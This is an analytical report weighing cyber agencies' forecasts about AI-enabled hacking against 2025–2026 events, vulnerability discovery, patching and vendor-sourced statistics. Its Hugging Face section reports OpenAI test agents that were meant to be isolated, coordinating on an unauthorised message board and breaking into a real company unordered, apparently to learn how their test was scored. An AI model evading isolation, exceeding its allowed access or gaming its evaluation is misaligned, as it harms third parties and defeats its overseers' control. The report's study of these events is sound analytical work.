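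The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported on 24 November included incidents in several sectors. According to Martin, the agency named Artex as the framework getting the most attention and listed five others. Artex was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools the agents ran gave "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". Yet it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both remarks can be true, because the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts at once and cost little to run. An attacker can therefore find more known weaknesses with the same tools.

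It is much weaker evidence of advanced attacks. The European Commission is an important target, but that doesn't mean the method was sophisticated. The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also described the frameworks as noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though it warned that future versions might be quieter.

The size of the rise is unknown, because the agency gave no count or baseline. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency described a rise that had begun in September. The review's figures stopped at the end of August, which may partly explain the apparent mismatch. Attackers may also have been switching to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway, in which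 case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total barely changed.

These reports also don't show how much the operators did. A victim's records may look much the same whether a person started the software and left or stayed and corrected it every few minutes. Some of these intrusions could have been fully automated in the ordinary sense, with a person only choosing the target. For the European Commission, the public accounts don't establish that.

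### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, and it may be the most autonomous intrusion on record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

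This was one of several similar cases. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The argument for counting the Hugging Face intrusion against the NCSC's forecast is that AI agents broke into a real company without a person choosing the target or directing them. They had more autonomy than in the 2025 espionage campaign, where people made the main decisions, or in a gang's use of Artex, where a person picks the victim.

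On the other hand, the NCSC was assessing a threat from hostile states and criminals. Its forecast appears alongside sentences about "skilled cyber actors", and no such actor directed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had supplied the models, the computing power and a hacking task, a combination few criminals could have matched that summer. This distinction matters for judging whether criminals can do without skilled staff, though it may not matter to a company worried about being the next victim, whose systems would be compromised either way. The incident shows that agents can attack unprompted, but not that a criminal could aim them at a chosen company and get what he wanted.

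It is also uncertain whether the attack was "advanced". Coordination among hundreds of agents was unusual, but a large group of attackers can succeed with simple methods. Intrusions that summer generally began with basic methods, which is a reason for caution about calling this one advanced.

### Has the May 2025 judgment failed?

The answer depends on three terms that the NCSC did not define. "Fully automated" could mean that AI does everything after a person chooses a target and starts the software, or that no person takes part at all. "Advanced" could cover any attack that moves through several stages of a company network, or only one that uses original methods against a defended target. The NCSC called the "development" of such attacks unlikely, and "development" could include building one in a laboratory or could require a hostile actor to use it.

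| Case | Real victim | Hostile actor | People's part in it | Was it advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Approved the main steps | Arguable; mostly known tools |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No | OpenAI set the test but didn't order the break-in | Uncertain |
| Artex and similar frameworks, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | At least choosing targets; otherwise unclear | Mostly not; known weaknesses |
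| Zero Energy, reported December 2026 | No | No | AISI set the goal | Original methods, but no defenders |

Under a loose definition, the event in the NCSC's forecast has happened. GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a hardened network without help, using original methods, which is enough if a successful laboratory attack counts as "development". If the definition requires a real victim but not a hostile actor or original methods, the Hugging Face incident met it 14 months after the NCSC published its forecast.

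No publicly documented case up to early December 2026 shows AI carrying out an intrusion by itself under a strict definition. That definition requires a hostile actor to attack a real, defended organisation by advanced means, with AI doing everything from entry to theft and nobody approving steps on the way. People took part in the espionage campaign, the frameworks have mostly exploited old weaknesses, and no hostile actor was behind the other two cases.

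The strict reading of who must carry out the attack seems fairer to the NCSC, which was writing for organisations that wanted to know what attackers would do to them. Few of those readers would have thought that a government test could settle the matter. Requiring that no person even choose the target would be less fair. Criminals want money from particular victims and spies want particular secrets, so they have reasons to stay involved however capable AI becomes. If the definition excluded all human choice, the forecast could go almost indefinitely without being proved wrong.

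On that reading, events had not contradicted the forecast by early December 2026, and it had up to 13 months left to run. Because an "unlikely" event happens about three times in ten, a confirmed attack in 2027 would not by itself show that the word was wrong.

The sentence after the forecast, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", has held up less well. It says that skilled people are necessary, so a test can count against it even if no criminal has tried to do without them. Since April 2026 it has been false for small, weakly defended networks once an attacker has a foothold, and Zero Energy extended that to a hardened network that nobody was monitoring. It may still be true where a security team is on duty, which AISI has yet to test.

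## Did the agencies foresee AI finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities?

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers only limited help in finding and exploiting software flaws. By May 2025 it thought such help would probably be AI's most significant effect on cyber attacks, and in 2026 AI models did begin finding serious flaws in large numbers. But these were general-purpose models from AI companies, whereas the NCSC had linked the gains in zero-days to attackers who could adapt models or build their own. Software makers also seem to have benefited before most attackers did.

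### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose the food distributor takes orders through a web portal, and the code that checks who is logged in has a mistake. An attacker first has to find the mistake, then work out whether it gives access to anything, because most mistakes are useless for breaking in. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and make it work reliably. Finally, the attacker looks for organisations that run the software and uses the exploit on them.

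A zero-day becomes a known vulnerability once the software's maker releases a fix, or patch. The patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the mistake was.

AI can therefore change one kind of threat a lot and the other hardly at all. Suppose an expert needs 40 days to find a flaw and 20 days to write the exploit. A zero-day requires both steps and takes 60 days, while a known vulnerability requires only the exploit and takes 20. If AI cuts the time for finding flaws by 90%, the zero-day drops to 24 days and the known vulnerability stays at 20. The same cut to exploit writing instead would reduce the zero-day to 42 days and the known vulnerability to 2.

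The defences differ too. Installing updates quickly stops attacks on known vulnerabilities but not on zero-days. Against those, a company has to rely on limiting what an intruder can reach and noticing the break-in. A company can't use a forecast about "vulnerabilities" in general to decide which of these defences to spend money on.

### The British judgments of 2024 and 2025

In the first assessment, NCSC analysts judged that AI was "likely" to make existing methods of vulnerability research and exploit development more efficient. They expected this work to still rely on human experts in the near term, so any limited gain was "highly likely" to go only to already capable attackers. They also thought training AI on good data would remain crucial until 2025, which favoured states with large collections of malware and exploits.

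The analysts were more confident in their forecast for known vulnerabilities. Attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner after patches came out, and the analysts thought AI "highly likely" to make this worse by finding vulnerable devices more quickly and precisely. They expected AI to speed up the search for victims more than the writing of exploits.

Fifteen months later, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most significant AI development in cyber attacks would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. In its 2024 table of uplift, it had rated AI's help to organised criminals with tools and exploits as only "minimal".

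The 2025 assessment also distinguishes known vulnerabilities from zero-days. The analysts wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, which would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly reduce it further. For zero-days, the analysts used the weaker term "highly likely" and limited the judgment to skilled attackers who could fine-tune AI models (train existing ones further for a special purpose) or build "sovereign" systems dedicated to exploiting vulnerabilities.

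The forecast that this would be the "most significant" development is hard to score, because the NCSC didn't say how to compare better exploits with, for example, better phishing. The NCSC still gave readers useful warning of the problem eleven months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew wide attention to it.

### What the other agencies wrote

Other agencies gave the subject less prominence until the spring of 2026. Neither Germany's BSI in 2024 nor France's ANSSI in February 2026 listed vulnerability research among attackers' main uses of AI. American officials stressed data extortion, and ENISA's annual reports mostly covered past events.

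After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, NCSC New Zealand relayed the company's statement that the model could identify zero-days and turn them into working exploits. The agency added that other frontier models could also find flaws, but that creating a working exploit with them was not automatic and that their safeguards made it harder. This was more informative than a general warning because it identified which step was still difficult. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, separate guidance from the agency, said that attackers were increasingly using AI to discover and exploit flaws, including zero-days.

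In early May the UK's NCSC warned of a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovered old flaws. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) attributes the phrase to Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, and reports the agency's view that highly skilled attackers could now find hidden flaws much faster. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) links the expected wave to technical debt, the maintenance and redesign that organisations have put off.

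The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in June that AI models helped attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond "from days or weeks to hours". The statement does not mention zero-days, and its claim about response time may not cover them, because the time to respond usually means the time to install a fix, and a zero-day has no fix to install.

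| Date | Agency | New flaws and zero-days | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | NCSC (UK) | Limited gains, "highly likely" only for attackers who are already capable | "Highly likely" to become harder to patch in time |
| May 2025 | NCSC (UK) | "Highly likely" gains for skilled attackers who can fine-tune or build models | "Almost certainly" easier to exploit by 2027 |
| Apr 2026 | NCSC New Zealand | Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days, according to Anthropic | No separate forecast |
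| May 2026 | NCSC (UK), as reported by ThaiCERT | Highly skilled attackers can find hidden flaws much faster | A "patch wave" is possible |
| Jun 2026 | Five Eyes agencies | No separate forecast reported | Less time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation |
| Jun 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Zero-days not mentioned | Time to respond down to hours in some cases |

In this table, only the two British assessments include probability words. The 2026 statements were easier to get right because the agencies had already seen what Mythos Preview could do.

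### Flaws found by AI

AI had found flaws in real software well before 2026. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built on its general-purpose Gemini models, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was officially released. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws automatically. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that were already in the software.

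Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to RUSI, while an earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, 14 of them highly severe. That is a twelvefold increase, but nobody has disclosed how severe the 271 were, and the two totals could also reflect different amounts of searching. NCSC New Zealand wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and web browsers.

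Anthropic used these results in Project Glasswing, its work with large technology companies and cyber security agencies to prepare for such models. As a result, many of the first people to learn about the flaws could fix them.

Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates after the Five Eyes warning in June. By November, according to Martin, Richard Horne was describing single updates that fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. AI may not explain all of this, since counts also depend on what each project calls a vulnerability.

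The British government also used AI to find flaws in its own systems. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week trial of frontier AI on its networks, then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Some of these issues may not be real, because AI tools also report flaws that don't exist. New Zealand's guidance tells organisations to plan for filtering out such false reports.

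So the patch wave Whitehouse predicted arrived within a few months. The NCSC deserves some credit for predicting it publicly in May, but the prediction was fairly safe because a model had already found thousands of flaws in popular software.

### The first criminal case

On 11 May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, which Google believed the group had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password) in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its errors in setting up the exploit probably interfered with that plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

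This seems to be the best-documented malicious case up to early December. The criminals had a working exploit, but the reports don't identify a victim. The flaw was also narrower than one that lets anyone take over a machine, because an attacker who skipped the second check would presumably still need a password.

News reports differ on which steps AI helped with. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) describes a chatbot helping to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* quotes a sentence from Google that covers only the exploit, which Google believed "was developed with AI". A person could have found the flaw and had AI write the exploit.

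Google didn't identify the model, but it did not believe the group had used Gemini and thought Mythos unlikely. The same report covers state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia that used AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. That fits the NCSC's expectation that skilled attackers would gain, but it doesn't show that these groups used AI to produce a working zero-day.

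### PHP2Shell

The largest test of patching came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by WordPress and many other web platforms. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the flaws affected 70% of the internet.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that the flaws had survived for years and that AI helped researchers turn them into working attacks and defenders test the fixes.

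The plan was to announce the flaws in a coordinated way, but details leaked first, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. PHP released its patches on 21 October. Attackers had been trying to use the flaws since 17 October, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass attempts began soon after the patches came out. PHP2Shell was therefore a zero-day until 21 October and a known vulnerability afterwards. Even a company that installs every update within an hour was exposed for the first four days.

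The recorded damage was smaller than the alarm suggested. Many website owners took their sites offline as a precaution. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the NCSC issued 110,000 notifications and alerts to British organisations, but these were warnings, not a count of break-ins. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and breached a network linked to the American government.

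None of these reports shows that the attackers used AI to find the flaws. The attackers may have learned about them from the leak or found them independently. If they relied on the leak, they benefited from AI without using it, because researchers had used AI to find the flaws that leaked. The agencies' forecasts of AI uplift cover only attackers who use AI themselves. Attackers will benefit indirectly more often if AI finds flaws faster than software makers can fix them in secret.

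### How quickly attackers exploit known flaws

The NCSC's May 2025 claim that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had "shrunk to days" agrees with industry data. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, calculated that attackers first exploited flaws an average of 63 days after a patch in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and 5 days in 2023.

Most of that fall happened before chatbots could have helped much with exploits, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI caused it. The average also leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

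PHP2Shell is consistent with the forecast that the time would fall further, but one leaked flaw in very popular software is weak evidence about the average. The Canadian estimate of "hours" applied only to some cases, and the Canadians didn't say how many. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", KBY Technologies reported. That advice shows how fast the agency thought attackers could move, but it isn't a measurement either.

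The part of the forecast about more attacks on unpatched systems has better support. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" that involved only old weaknesses, though the size of the rise is unknown.

### Was the route wrong?

The NCSC foresaw AI finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. AI-assisted vulnerability research became one of cyber agencies' main concerns within a year of the NCSC's forecast, and well before 2027. It is less clear whether its analysts foresaw how this would happen or who would gain.

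The analysts linked the zero-day gains to fine-tuned models and dedicated national systems, but Anthropic developed Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model. Evidence that general-purpose models could produce such gains was available when the analysts wrote, because Google had announced Big Sleep's discovery six months earlier.

The NCSC's zero-day sentence applied to a particular group of attackers and did not rule out gains for anyone else, so gains by other attackers would not prove it wrong. Its analysts were also partly right about what such a system requires, since building Mythos Preview took a great deal of money, data and expertise. They had expected these to matter mainly in the hands of states, but a company had them first.

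However, the analysts also wrote in the same assessment that in the near term "only highly capable state actors" with investment, good training data and expertise could harness AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would "almost certainly" use or adapt commercial and open models. The analysts foresaw that criminals would turn to general models, but they seem to have expected those models to be less useful for the most advanced work.

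Google's case of a criminal group using AI to write an exploit doesn't settle whether zero-day gains would go mainly to well-resourced attackers. The group apparently had no state backing, which counts against that idea. But nobody has identified the model, so it could have been one fine-tuned for hacking, and writing one flawed exploit is far short of AI's full potential.

The agencies more clearly failed to foresee who would benefit first. The first large gains went to software makers, who used AI to find and fix their own flaws. The NCSC did write that AI would help owners and developers secure their systems, but it gave no probability and did not indicate how much AI would help. A reader would have expected defence to improve slowly and hostile states to gain a serious new tool.

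The mistake had practical consequences, because a government that expects the danger to come from specialised systems will watch foreign laboratories and collections of exploits. If the danger comes from general models, the government needs to pay more attention to when AI companies release them, who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how soon open models catch up. The timing for open models matters because nobody can withdraw one that attackers have already downloaded.

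The January 2024 forecast should be judged differently because it covered two years, and Mythos Preview appeared about three months after that period ended. Public evidence from those two years is consistent with limited gains for attackers, although Big Sleep and the DARPA systems showed that researchers could already do more. The forecast was also based on the assumption of no AI breakthrough.

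### Why discoveries rose faster than attacks

In September and again in early November 2026, Martin reported that attacks had not yet risen to match the surge in vulnerability discoveries and patches. This gap probably has more than one explanation.

Software makers and their partners had early access to the strongest models, so they found many flaws before attackers did. If a maker finds and fixes a flaw first, and every user installs the patch, the flaw never leads to an attack.

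Vulnerability counts also include many flaws that are of little use to an attacker because they are hard to reach or give access to nothing valuable. RUSI's commentary puts the price of a browser zero-day exploit at between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, which reflects how much work it takes to turn a flaw into a dependable exploit.

Most attackers didn't need new methods, either. Constantin reported that familiar ones still accounted for most successful attacks. If a gang can already break into more companies than it has time to steal from, a larger supply of flaws won't help it much. The NCSC wrote in its annual review that even state-linked hackers often used flaws for which a patch existed but the victim hadn't installed it.

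Some attacks will also have gone unseen. RUSI cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Spies use good ones sparingly to keep them secret, so officials might not learn for years about zero-days that states found with AI in 2026.

Defenders' discoveries may also have reduced attackers' stock of exploits. A state that keeps ten exploits with an average life of 6.9 years has to replace between one and two a year. If AI helped software makers find the same flaws and the average life fell to one year, the state would have to replace ten a year. AI would then have to make the state's own researchers about seven times as productive just to keep the stock at ten.

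But the patches create a danger of their own, which may take longer to appear. The average number of unpatched flaws in a company's systems equals the rate at which new patches arrive multiplied by the average time the company takes to install them:

open flaws = patches per month × months to install

If the distributor gets 10 relevant patches a month and takes a month to install each one, it has 10 unpatched flaws at any time. If AI raises that to 50 patches a month and the distributor still takes a month to install each one, it has 50 unpatched flaws, and attackers can study the patch for each. To get back to 10, it would have to install each patch in about six days. AI-driven discovery therefore makes software safer for companies that can keep up with the patches and more dangerous for those that can't, which is close to the "digital divide" that the NCSC thought almost certain in May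 2025.

The lack of a matching rise in attacks is therefore weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but stronger evidence against the idea that each newly discovered flaw leads to more attacks.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Two NCSC statements from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In September the agency's Dave Chismon wrote that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In November its annual review forecast that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders".

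Chismon was writing about letting AI act by itself. This is so much riskier in defence than in attack that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He therefore thought AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up, and that making autonomous defence safe was still an unsolved problem. For now, he recommended low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports for human analysts.

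In its annual review, the NCSC argued that defenders have an advantage over intruders because they own or operate the network, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour on it. It added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

Both can be true if attackers benefit sooner and defenders could eventually benefit more, but the NCSC has not said so explicitly. Chismon gave no date by which defence would catch up. The review's condition makes its forecast almost impossible to disprove, because if attackers do better, the agency can say that defenders didn't invest enough.

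Finding vulnerabilities is a good test of Chismon's argument because it has the clear measure of success that he said defenders usually lack. A software maker can check whether a reported flaw is real much as an attacker can, which may be why defenders have done so well at finding them. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents the AI Security Institute's work with the NCSC, also includes hardening systems among the ways AI could help defenders.

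The difficulty Chismon described comes afterwards, when thousands of organisations have to install the fix without breaking anything. For the distributor, an update that stops the ordering system on a busy morning could cost as much as a small attack. The NCSC's December advice to patch within hours leaves less time to test each update, so it reduces the risk of a break-in partly by accepting more risk that an update will break something. The advice doesn't help with systems too old to receive updates, which the agency wants organisations to take offline.

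## How much do the assessments rest on reports from AI companies and security vendors?

Most of the public evidence that attackers use AI comes from companies that sell AI models or security products. Companies supplied 30 of the 34 sources cited in the AI section of ENISA's 2025 report. The intelligence agencies also have secret sources and their own incident records, but they don't publish how much each kind of source contributed to a judgment.

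### What the agencies disclose

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, but it has no footnotes. Readers can't tell whether its judgment that AI was already improving phishing came from intercepted messages, a security company or a blog post.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security promises readers "as much justification as possible" without exposing secrets. Its 2025-2026 assessment has more than 150 footnotes, twelve of them in the part on AI. The centre's own evidence, which comes from defending government networks and from foreign intelligence, is more visible in some parts than in others. It published its own incident data on ransomware, including average growth of 26% a year since 2021, but its only statistics on AI were a worldwide count of publicly reported incidents.

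The U.S. Intelligence Community used no footnotes in its 2026 assessment and cited no AI company or security vendor. It did name public sources on other subjects, such as the border agency's migration figures and a Norwegian institute's count of armed conflicts.

ENISA is much more open about its sources. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, taken mostly from open sources, with anonymised information added from member states and partner organisations. ENISA (2025) wrote in its methodology that its analysts score the quality of their sources. The report's section on AI shows no scores, but it marks some claims with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

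France's ANSSI also names many of its sources, including Google, the NCSC and Ukraine's cyber defence department, and adds findings from its own investigations. Germany's BSI seems to have based its 2024 paper mostly on published research and available tools. Australia's ASD bases much of its annual report on calls and incident reports from Australians.

### Counting ENISA's footnotes

ENISA's section on AI can be compared with the same report's section on how hacktivists, criminals and state hackers are becoming more alike.

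| Type of source | Section on AI | Section on converging groups |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | 24 | 8 |
| Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 4 | 3 |
| Other companies | 2 | 2 |
| News outlets | 2 | 9 |
| Official bodies | 1 | 4 |
| Academic and other | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 29 |

Companies account for 88% of the notes on AI and 45% of the notes on converging groups. The only official source on AI is a Europol publication on voice phishing. Part of the difference arises because newspapers and courts cover sabotage and election interference more than malware. Some sources fit two categories, since Google and Microsoft both sell security products.

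ENISA cites little public evidence for some of its own judgments, though member states may have told it more in private. Boutemeur and colleagues wrote that the appearance of supposedly stand-alone criminal systems such as Xanthorox AI "likely indicates" a move towards custom tools on local servers. The only source in their note is a web page from a company that trains people for security exams.

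### What AI companies and vendors can see

Suppose the gang that wants a ransom from the food distributor uses a commercial AI model. The company that runs the model can see the account, how the gang pays for it, and every prompt and answer. If the gang uses the model as an agent, the company can also see the commands the model issues and their results.

The company can't see the distributor's network except for what passes through the model. It may see the model draft a ransom demand but never learn whether the distributor paid. It also can't see any work the gang does with a rival's model or with an open model on the gang's own computer.

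A security vendor sees the victim's side. Its products monitor the distributor's email and computers, so it can collect the phishing message and the malware and perhaps follow the thieves through the network. But it doesn't see the prompts, so it has to infer from this evidence whether AI was involved. It also knows little about organisations that aren't its customers.

These blind spots make trends hard to read. For example, if 60 gangs use AI through commercial services and the AI companies catch a third of them, the companies can report 20 cases. If half of the 60 then switch to open models, the companies will catch only 10 at the same rate, although just as many gangs use AI as before. Public cases could therefore become rarer while the problem stayed the same or grew.

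AI companies can also report attacks sooner because they watch their own accounts. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that public reports of a spying campaign typically appear between six months and more than four years later. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. Boutemeur and colleagues also say that more reporting on a threat may reflect readers' interests rather than a rise in attacks.

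### The AI companies' threat reports

OpenAI and Microsoft published the first reports of this kind in February 2024, describing five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models. The companies had worked together but published separately, so a count of publications would include two reports of one investigation.

Google published its count of state-linked Gemini users in early 2025. ENISA cites both Google and OpenAI for the finding that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used chatbots mainly as research assistants. Because the two companies were watching different products, their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft a year earlier.

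Microsoft's February 2025 account came from its lawsuit against people who used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and then sold the access to others. A company has more to lose by exaggerating in court than in a blog post, but the case was about illegal access to AI, not break-ins at other companies.

Anthropic's reports of August and November 2025 went further than the earlier ones by describing whole operations, in which AI was involved from researching targets to sorting stolen data. Google relied on different evidence in its zero-day case of May 2026. It had the criminals' exploit but not their prompts, so it could say that AI had probably helped but could not name the model.

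Reports like these are good evidence that something happened at least once, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because each company chooses which cases to publish and seldom discloses how many it found. They also can't show what the attacker would have achieved without AI, which is needed to measure uplift.

### The extortion case of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped find targets, get into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

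Seven months later Gabbard told the Senate intelligence committee that AI would increasingly shape cyber operations. Her only example was from August 2025, when "cyber actors used an AI tool" for data extortion against government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not name Anthropic or Claude, but the month, the crime and the victims match Anthropic's account.

The case isn't in the written assessment she was presenting. In that document, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote only that AI has "the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, and the section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI. So the most specific American statement on AI and hacking that spring came from a speech, and the speech's only example had come from a company.

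The agencies could have confirmed the case themselves, since Anthropic said it had given technical details to the authorities and some of the victims may have gone to the FBI. But senators who heard the example had no way of knowing that its public source was a company, and could easily have taken it for a finding by American intelligence.

Defense One (2026) changed the account again by describing the operation as "China-run", which Gabbard had not said. Anthropic had described the attacker as a criminal, not a government. The reporter may have confused the case with the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic did attribute to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Someone who read all three accounts without comparing dates and victims might have counted two AI-assisted extortion campaigns, one criminal and one Chinese.

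### Where the 80% figure came from

ENISA's best-known number on AI came from KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training. In March 2025 KnowBe4 (2025) announced that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed, which dated from mid-September 2024 to mid-February 2025, "exhibited some use of AI". According to Dyer's *Key Takeaways from the KnowBe4 2025 Phishing Threat Trends Report*, the report's statistics come from the company's own email security product unless it cites another source.

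The claim became broader as others repeated it:

| Where it appeared | What the figure described |
|---|---|
| KnowBe4, March 2025 | Phishing emails that the company analysed |
| ENISA's section on AI | "All phishing emails identified" in that period, reportedly |
| ENISA's summary | Observed social engineering activity worldwide, reportedly |
| A news item on the ENISA report | Social engineering incidents globally |
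| KnowBe4's blog, October 2025 | Social engineering activity worldwide, quoted from ENISA |

The largest change happened within ENISA's report. The summary at the front extends KnowBe4's email finding, cited in a later section, to social engineering in general, which includes phone calls and text messages that an email filter does not scan. CADE's news item, *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe*, then dropped the word "reportedly".

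KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) then quotes the 80% figure as ENISA's, without mentioning that KnowBe4 had produced it. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, in which a claim returns to its source looking like independent confirmation. The post ends with an offer to demonstrate one of the company's products.

The original figure is hard to evaluate even in its narrowest form. "Some use of AI" could mean that a model wrote the whole email or that it corrected one sentence, and KnowBe4's announcement doesn't explain how the company could tell. Software that detects AI writing also raises false alarms. If a detector catches every AI-written email but also flags some human ones, the true share is

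AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches every AI-written email and flags 82.6% of all emails. The true share of AI-written emails is about 82% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, but about 65% if it wrongly flags half of them.

A study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, another email security company, addressed this problem. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that the researchers assumed people had written nearly every email sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they calculated the false alarm rate from the share of those emails that their detectors flagged. They cautiously estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of the emails used in business email compromise.

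Those numbers and KnowBe4's could both be right, because the emails came from different customers and "some use" is a looser test than having AI write the text. But business email compromise is the kind of targeted deception that worries the agencies most, and 14% gives a very different impression from 80%. ENISA would have served its readers better by giving both numbers and explaining what each measured.

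### Five reports or one?

Repetition matters because people reasonably become more confident when several sources agree. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Seeing one such report should triple the odds that the claim is true. Five independent reports should triple the odds five times:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

If four of the five merely repeat the other one, they add nothing, and the odds go up by a factor of 3.

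If an analyst initially gives a claim a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 243 gives 27 to 1, or about 96%, which is "almost certain" on the British scale. Multiplying them by 3 gives 1 to 3, or 25%, which is "unlikely". The analyst would have read the same number of reports in both cases.

The 80% figure appears in five places in the table above, and all five go back to KnowBe4's analysis of its own emails. In 2026 KnowBe4 produced a newer figure of 86%, according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*. The newer figure adds some evidence, but less than an independent one would, because if KnowBe4's method counts too many emails as AI-assisted, it probably did so both times.

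Most claims are harder to trace to a source. The NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and ENISA all wrote that attackers now exploit software flaws within days of disclosure. The agencies may have seen this in their own cases, or they may all have read the same vendor's statistics, such as Mandiant's average of five days for 2023. The NCSC gives no source for the claim, so readers can't tell whether its evidence is independent of the Canadian centre's.

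ENISA's report would have added some evidence of its own if the agency had compared KnowBe4's number with data from its member states and found rough agreement. But the word "reportedly" suggests that ENISA repeated the number without checking it.

### Reasons for distrust

Commercial interests could bias reports from security vendors and AI companies. A security vendor sells more when customers are frightened. An AI company's motives are more mixed, because a report of misuse advertises how capable its model is and how closely it watches its users, but also exposes it to lawsuits and regulation. The bias could therefore go either way, as companies may publicise impressive attacks they stopped and keep quiet about embarrassing ones they missed.

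Outsiders also have trouble checking reports that lack technical indicators, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers. Critics made this complaint about Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

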